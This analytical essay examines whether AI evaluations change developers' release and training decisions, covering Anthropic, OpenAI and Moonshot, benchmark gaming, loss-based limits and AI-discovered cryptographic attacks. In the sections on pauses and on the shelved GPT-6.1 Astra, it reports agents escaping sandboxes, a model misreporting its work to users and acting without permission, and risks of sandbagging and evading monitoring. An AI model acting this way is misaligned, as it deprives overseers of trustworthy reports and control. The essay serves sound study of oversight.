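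| Next Claude model (Anthropic, November 2026) | Delayed the start of training | At least six weeks |

### Safeguards added on suspicion

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain and use biological or chemical weapons. In the model's system card, the technical report published with it, Anthropic described a small trial in which people drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model's help scored 63 per cent on average, and those with only the internet scored 25 per cent.

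Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model crossed the threshold, though it had not established that it did. It added filters that block dangerous questions about weapons and improved its protection against theft of the weights. The test results probably led to these safeguards, because Anthropic had released its previous model three months earlier without them. Anthropic still released the new model, and most users would not have noticed a difference.

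OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. The company treated the product as having reached OpenAI's "High" level for biology, one below Critical, although the company had no definitive evidence that the product could help a beginner cause severe harm.

By December, OpenAI had gone further. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk*, reports that the company had begun to assume that new models could pose a high risk and was training them to respond safely to harmful requests. Acting before a test gives a bad result is good for safety, but it makes the effect of testing harder to detect, because OpenAI would have added the safeguards whatever the next test found.

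### Restricting a model that finds flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because it had found that the model could discover and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic instead gave access to selected companies and other organisations that maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

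This was a stronger response than the one to Claude Opus 4, because most customers could not use the model at all. Anthropic attributed the restriction to an ability it had measured, even though it had a clear commercial interest in selling the model widely. But the organisations it chose to give access began using the model for the same ability that worried Anthropic. If they fixed flaws faster than attackers found them, that use would have reduced the danger. The three questions from the start of this history therefore have different answers here. The tests did not prevent use, but they may have made harmful use less likely and the decision about release better informed.

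### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical level for hacking. The company stopped any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

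After further tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. By then, the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model.

Of the decisions about dangerous abilities, this one comes closest to the process Shevlane and colleagues had in mind. OpenAI had written the rule beforehand, and it linked the slowdown to the test results in its announcements. The timing is also consistent with that link, although OpenAI was also dealing with the break-in at Hugging Face, which may have made its managers more cautious. OpenAI said that Astra played no part in the break-in.

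The rule required a delay and better safeguards but did not call for OpenAI to give up the model. On the day of the first announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was working to make Astra generally available and needed only "a little longer to do this safely". The finding therefore changed how and when people would get the model, much as the fallout from Sedan led Livermore to work on cleaner explosives.

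### Pauses after escapes

OpenAI's training pauses are weaker evidence that tests restrain developers. On 18 August the company announced it was pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI also began rewriting its safety rules and tightened the sandboxes, the closed computer environments where it trains and tests models.

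OpenAI's statement cited both the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for urgency. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) emphasised the break-in. Both reasons supported a pause, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the test results would have been enough without the break-in.

The second pause had a simpler cause. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox again in September, despite the improvements the company had made over the summer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Since then it has run frontier training without live internet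 access, and it can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

The company stopped to repair its laboratory after something went wrong there. Accidents at American federal laboratories in 2014 also led to a pause in pathogen research. In both cases the research revealed a danger by causing an accident, which does little to justify more research under the same conditions. OpenAI's second pause also halted evaluations, so for eleven days the company treated the danger of testing as outweighing what it expected to learn.

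### A finished model that OpenAI did not release

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was also more deceptive than they were, sometimes giving users a false account of what it had or hadn't done. She said it was also more prone to pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, and that it sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

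These were alignment evaluations, not tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

This is the best evidence so far that a test result can stop an AI developer from releasing a model. The company had a finished product, a launch planned within weeks and competitors close behind. The case also allows a fairly close comparison, because the company released another model in the same series, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). The two versions of Astra differed in other ways, and OpenAI was tightening its standards at the time, but they are still easier to compare than Plowshare and the Soviet programme.

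The result did not deter OpenAI from building such models. Zeff reports that the company chose to work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. Customers had to wait about a month longer for an improved model, and a developer that often replaces its models can drop one with little loss. The decision would have been much harder if GPT-6.1 had been the only new model OpenAI expected to finish that year.

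It is also unclear how useful the improvements would have been to customers. People who rely on a model for long tasks may not want one that misreports what it has done. OpenAI's safety standard and its commercial interest could therefore both have favored holding back. A stronger test of restraint would be a model that customers liked but that was dangerous mainly to other people.

### Restraint without a bad result

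The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the Chinese company left cyberattack material out of the model's training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so this removed about a sixth of the improvement.

The scores measure the precaution's effect, but they do not establish that a worrying score led Moonshot to take it. They also show how hard it is to remove one ability from a generally capable model, since much of what makes a model good at hacking also makes it good at programming. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), so anyone with suitable data and enough computing power can now try to train the missing skills back in.

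Anthropic held back at an earlier stage. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of the model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

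This model did not exist yet, so no test could have found a fault in it. Anthropic may have extrapolated from tests of earlier models, but Amodei said the company delayed because it had set itself a higher standard than it could meet at the time. In this respect the delay resembles the decision to give up work on mirror cells, except that Anthropic still intends to build its model.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used a model of AI progress to estimate how much the six-week delay would matter. The median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two to three days later, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is this small largely because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

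This estimate covers only how long the delay postpones danger, and the delay could also be valuable because of what Anthropic does with the time. If six weeks of security work stopped someone from stealing the weights, the benefit would be much larger than the three-day estimate suggests. But the estimate is strong evidence against assuming that an announced pause slows AI by as long as the pause lasts.

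Lifland expects another of Amodei's measures to have more effect. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Lifland estimates that a company following this rule throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For legislation, Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that limits on what staff do with a new model can matter more than when training starts.

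### A withdrawn promise and a cleared release

In February 2026, nine months before the delay, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy had included this commitment. The new version separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company argued that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors carried on.

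A threshold does little to restrain a company that will obey it only until doing so becomes expensive. Gardiner expected a moratorium among scientists to fail in this way. The later delay shows that a company can hold back without having promised to, but it also shows the limits of voluntary restraint, since Anthropic chose when to stop, for how long, and what would count as enough improvement. In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

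Tests can also give a company reason to go ahead. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate the worst that a skilled attacker might do with them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reported that this version was still less capable than o3, a model that OpenAI already offered and had placed below its High threshold. It also added little to what other published models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

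That is a reasonable use of a test, and a more demanding one than checking the model as customers would receive it. If every test led to a restriction, nobody could learn much from the results. But publishing weights is irreversible, so wrongly releasing a model does more harm than delaying it unnecessarily. Comparing a model with others already published also allows the danger to grow steadily, because each company can pass the test with a model only slightly more dangerous than those available.

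### How far to believe the companies

Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies that made them. No outsider has seen the private records that would show whether a test score changed a manager's mind. A company might also have reasons to present an ordinary delay as a precaution. In the discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would now use its computers for later stages of training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public false claim. Anthropic had also sold shares to the public less than two weeks before the announcement, so misleading investors about its plans could have legal consequences.

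Some announcements are more credible than others. A company that calls its model too good at hacking for general release is also advertising the model's capability. OpenAI gained nothing comparable by admitting that GPT-6.1 Astra misled its users. Cancelling a planned launch is also a bigger sacrifice than adding a filter, and outsiders can check that the launch did not happen.

Little research so far has examined whether evaluations change decisions. Most work on the subject, including *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examines what companies have promised. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), by Zach Stein-Perlman, examines the evidence they have published. It found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually failed to explain why their results, which often looked strong, meant that a model was safe. If a company doesn't say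 beforehand which score would change its decision, nobody can tell afterwards whether the score affected it.

Outsiders can't calculate how often a bad test result leads a company to delay or cancel a model, because companies don't publish a full list of the versions they test. A company may quietly drop a dangerous version early in development, which would make tests look less effective than they are. It may also release a model after a worrying result that it never publishes, which would make tests look more effective than they are.

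Outside evaluators could fill some of these gaps. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have roughly the same access as employees and can check whether its safety practices operate as described. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but it calls full safety cases an aspiration. Lifland wants governments to be able to block releases and internal training, but expects disputed judgements because the science of assessing these risks is so immature. An embedded evaluator could at least record what managers knew when they made their decisions. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet establish this even for GPT-6.1 Astra.

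## When tests of dangerous AI abilities become goals or tools

Giving evaluators the same access as employees would help outsiders judge how a company acts on its tests, but it would not address the worry that a test can help produce the ability it measures. A team that can score how well a model writes software or breaks codes can also tell which changes make the next model better at those tasks. Once developers try to raise the score, the test becomes a capability target, even if its makers built it for another purpose.

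### From risk measure to scoreboard

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, is a public example of this change. The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023 and took its problems from real bug reports in open-source software. A model reads the report and the code, then writes a repair, which must pass hidden tests. OpenAI had engineers check 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 that seemed fair. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this as work for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which the ability to finish software tasks unaided was a key part of the "Medium" level of risk from a model acting autonomously.

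Under the first version of the framework, OpenAI could release any model rated Medium or below with safeguards in place. The test therefore measured progress towards a level that had few consequences, and companies had good reason to advertise a good result. The score soon became a standard figure in announcements of new models.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised others to stop too. Engineers had re-examined 138 problems that an earlier model often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Some of the hidden tests required a function to have a particular name that was not in the bug report. OpenAI also found that its own model, one of Anthropic's and one of Google's could each recall details of some problems or their solutions,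 so all three had been trained on some of this material.

Anthropic still reported a score for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced that April, and Mentat's *The benchmark ceiling* gives that score as 93.9 per cent. Of the 138 problems, 82 were faulty. Those 82 made up about 16 per cent of the whole set, so a model that solved every fair problem and no faulty one would score about 84 per cent. To reach 93.9, Claude must have passed at least 50 of the faulty problems, either by guessing what the hidden tests required or by having memorised it.

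Memorised answers undermine the score, but they also weaken the claim that testing advances dangerous abilities, because a model that has memorised the answers is no better at repairing unfamiliar software. Competition over a test makes models more capable only if developers respond with training that carries over to other work. Some of them surely did, but they also sell coding tools and had a strong commercial reason to improve them even without the test. It is plausible that the competition produced better programming models sooner, but this is still conjecture.

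Public tests of general knowledge become less useful in a similar way. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a broad exam published in 2020, rose from 43.9 per cent for GPT-3 to 90.2 per cent for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the exam's questions contain errors, so scores had little room left to rise, and companies stopped reporting them.

### Does a rising score mean anybody aimed at it?

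METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. People now use this "time horizon" to track AI progress in general. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares it with Epoch's own index, which combines many tests, and finds that both began rising faster in 2024. The change roughly coincided with developers' growing use of reinforcement learning.

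*Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that METR's longer tasks also demand more specialised knowledge. The time horizon therefore reflects programming skill and knowledge of machine learning as well as the ability to keep working on a long task. If so, a developer that improves its model's programming for ordinary customers will raise the time horizon without trying to.

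*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability and found that many of the safety scores rose with general ability. A company could then present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. Scores on tests of dangerous abilities can rise for the same reason, because a model that gets better at biology in general will usually get better at the dangerous parts of it. A rising score on such a test is therefore poor evidence that the test led anyone to pursue the dangerous ability.

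### Training tasks, and drawing out an ability

Reuse in training is a more direct route. A programming test consists of a task, an isolated computer to work on and an automatic grader, and reinforcement learning needs the same parts. SWE-smith, a 2025 project from a team that includes some of SWE-bench's creators, produces tens of thousands of such tasks for training and then measures the trained model on SWE-bench Verified. Copying the test's form without its questions is a sensible way to teach programming. The leakage OpenAI found in its audit was accidental, because the problems came from public code that many developers train on.

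Reusing a faulty test in training could teach a model unwanted behavior as well as spoil its score. If a developer rewarded a model for passing the hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified, for example, the model could learn to guess what those tests check instead of doing what the user asked. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's views about AI speed limits, says the company has thousands of training environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Companies publish few of their training tasks, so outsiders can seldom find out whether any of a company's environments began as a test of dangerous abilities.

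Evaluators also need ways to draw out everything a model can do. A 2024 commentary, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, pointed out that testers with shallow access might miss an ability that users later find with more time and newer techniques. OpenAI trained a worst-case version of gpt-oss as a careful measurement, but in doing so it created a model with more of the dangerous ability than the one it published.

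A little encouragement is sometimes enough to bring out a dangerous ability in a model. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes asking Claude Mythos Preview for a better attack on a weakened form of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data. Claude at first insisted that nothing was left to find. A researcher replied that models tend not to try because they think the problem is impossible, and Claude then rewrote its own working set-up to look for new ideas. After three more substantive messages and about three days, it found one. Anthropic published the messages, so readers learned that persistence works.

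Demonstrations like this might also attract money or government interest. Anthropic gave advance copies of its results to the US government and to companies, so officials heard about the ability early. This does not show that any agency wanted to use it or that investors paid more for Anthropic because of it. Both are reasonable guesses, since the government already employs code-breakers and Anthropic was about to sell shares.

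### A limit distorts effort too

In late 2026 the leading developers argued over whether one of their own research measures could serve as a limit. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next fragment of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Developers usually work with its logarithm, called loss, which is lower when the model predicts better. They measure it after pretraining, before any reinforcement learning.

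Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that its models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. That is a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki puts the next range of interest at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

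The figures were also news to OpenAI's competitors, as Pachocki acknowledged, and a warning to outsiders. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes a suspicion that the change is partly an artefact of measurement, since OpenAI tests on a small amount of text.

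Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve in reply. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, most obviously that it doesn't reflect what a model learns after pretraining. GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149. A falling limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

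Outsiders can't recompute the index behind these scores, but OpenAI's own figures support the point. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being nearly three years apart. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training, which a limit on loss alone would not have restricted.

Kaplan also thinks the loss figure is easy to manipulate. According to 凤凰网科技, he warned that a developer could, at almost no cost, adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Developers have a reason to do this when they are approaching a limit, and to make the loss look better when they are competing to reach a target. Such manipulation would gradually make the loss useless as a measure of the model's ability. OpenAI and Anthropic also each measure loss on their own private code, so nobody can compare their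 figures directly.

The last objection is that a rule can shift effort toward more dangerous methods. Suppose a developer has $30 million to spend, and a point of ability costs $1 million through pretraining and $2 million through reinforcement learning. The developer spends it all on pretraining and gains 30 points. Now a rule caps pretraining at 10 points, so the developer spends the remaining $20 million on reinforcement learning and ends up with 20 points. The cap has cut the model's ability by a third, but if each point gained through reinforcement learning is three times as dangerous as one from pretraining, total danger rises from 30 to 40. In this example, the cap does net harm whenever a dollar spent on reinforcement learning creates more danger than a dollar spent on pretraining.

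Kaplan thinks something like this is likely, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue rewards in unintended ways. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds from the same reply that developers could use a pause in pretraining to find better training methods. A limit would still have some use despite these problems. In the example, the cap makes the model less capable, and a second cap on reinforcement learning would close the gap.

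Kaplan also suggests tracking a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but a developer could understate them by testing half-heartedly. A model might also underperform on purpose, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists among the risks the company is still learning to assess. Kaplan would rely partly on outsiders to prevent this, including independent testers and evaluators working inside companies. The Rupture Brief points out that OpenAI's two essays on limits propose no outside checks.

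### When a correct answer is an attack

In most tests of dangerous abilities, a high score only indicates what a model might do, but in cryptography the answer can itself be harmful. HAWK was a method for signing digital messages so that even a quantum computer could not forge the signature. It was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview work on it.

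HAWK hides a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and its security depends on how hard the disguised grid is to recognise. Researchers had proved that a certain hidden symmetry would help an attacker, but nobody knew whether it could be found efficiently. Claude, working with a researcher who was not an expert in the field, found it in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. This cut the work needed to recover a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to provide the intended security.

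Anthropic told the designers of HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, about the attack in June 2026 and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to DoNews' *Claude发现HAWK后量子签名漏洞致其退出NIST标准*, a Chinese news brief. Longer keys would have removed the efficiency that justified the scheme.

This is as clear an example of research deterring use as any from Plowshare or the pathogen disputes. A study found a fault, the people who wanted the technology accepted the finding, and nobody yet depended on HAWK. The standards competition existed to find such faults, and other candidates could take HAWK's place. But the same work advanced the ability to break codes. If banks had already been using HAWK, attackers could have used the discovery against them until they replaced it.

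AI may have brought the discovery of HAWK's weakness forward only slightly. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes Leo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, as saying that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A person reached similar results later the same week, though it is unclear whether that person already knew of Claude's success, which would have been a large hint. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) finds no fundamentally new mathematics in the attack, only familiar tools that Claude applied more thoroughly than anyone had before. Such thorough work is now easy to repeat, so other old designs may be broken in the same way.

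Anthropic and several universities then turned this kind of work into a public test, *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), which contains 191 cryptographic designs, mostly from past standards competitions. Of these, 49 already had a published practical attack, and the other 142 had none that the researchers knew of. A model must write a program that breaks the design, and the test runs the program to check that it works. The five models tested broke between 65 and 86 per cent of the first group, and between 6 and 12 full-strength designs in the second.

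Running the test produced new attacks. Two of the models independently found how to recover the secret key of a design called SpoC, a weakness that the researchers believe nobody had reported. Few people use these rejected designs, so little harm followed. But the collection also includes a harder set of problems based on weakened versions of widely used ciphers, where any progress would matter in practice. One of the five models has public weights, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the exercise without a company's permission.

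Finding flaws is riskier in ordinary software than in a standards competition, because people are already using the faulty product. Anthropic acknowledges that models now find so many bugs that the people who check and fix those bugs struggle to keep up. Even one result can take a long time to check. Claude took about a week to develop its attack on weakened AES, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

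Finding a flaw protects people only once someone repairs it, and until then attackers have a reason to steal any list of such flaws. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, but the value of that head start depended on how quickly they could fix what they found, and a model that is better at finding flaws does little to speed up repairs.

### What evaluators can answer

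Fluri and colleagues defend their test by arguing that nobody can track an ability without measuring it, and that designers can use the same tasks to find weaknesses in a cipher before anyone deploys it. Three of the eight authors work at Anthropic, so this defence comes partly from an AI developer.

Developers would measure their models even if no outsider did. OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019. *Epoch AI*, a short guide to the research group, describes how Anthropic adapted the group's index for internal use and added hundreds of tests, most of them its own. An outside test is therefore less likely to give a large company a goal it would otherwise lack, and the company learns little from it that it could not find out for itself. Outside tests mainly benefit governments, customers and other researchers, who would otherwise have to take the company's word.

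The evaluators' best reply is that a rule for restricting a model needs a trigger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids the release of a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and requires safeguards during development at the Critical level. Without tests of hacking ability, OpenAI could not have applied that rule to Astra. But this reply covers only tests whose results can trigger restrictions. SWE-bench Verified helped to define a level at which OpenAI could still release its models, so it did much more to advertise them than to restrict them. OpenAI also expects measurement and safeguards together to let it "safely unlock the benefits" of abilities that can help or harm, so its tests are partly preparation for using those abilities.

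Keeping the tasks private limits their reuse, but it also has drawbacks. After its experience with SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended that experts write new tests privately and asked for help building them.

| | Open testing | Closed testing |
|---|---|---|
| Example | SWE-bench Verified, CryptanalysisBench | Loss on OpenAI's private code |
| Finding faults in the test | Anyone can look | Only people the owner admits |
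| Comparing companies | Easy until models have seen the answers | Hard if each company uses its own tasks |
| Accidental use in training | Likely | Unlikely |
| Deliberate use in training | Open to every developer | Open to whoever holds the tasks |
| Who learns of a new attack | Potentially everyone | The testers, and anyone they tell |

An independent tester can avoid some of these problems by keeping the tasks itself and giving every company the same ones. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview before release, and Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) appeared alongside the announcement of a pilot moving towards embedded evaluations at OpenAI. A company may still be able to record the tasks as they pass through its computers, so the tester needs a way to check that nobody keeps them for training.

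How much to publish should depend on who can act on the result first. HAWK's designers could withdraw it before anyone relied on it, so publishing the attack did far more good than harm. Attackers could immediately use a working method for breaking into power stations, while the operators might need years to replace their equipment. For a test of that ability, testers can publish the score and how they obtained it while keeping the tasks and the successful answers private.
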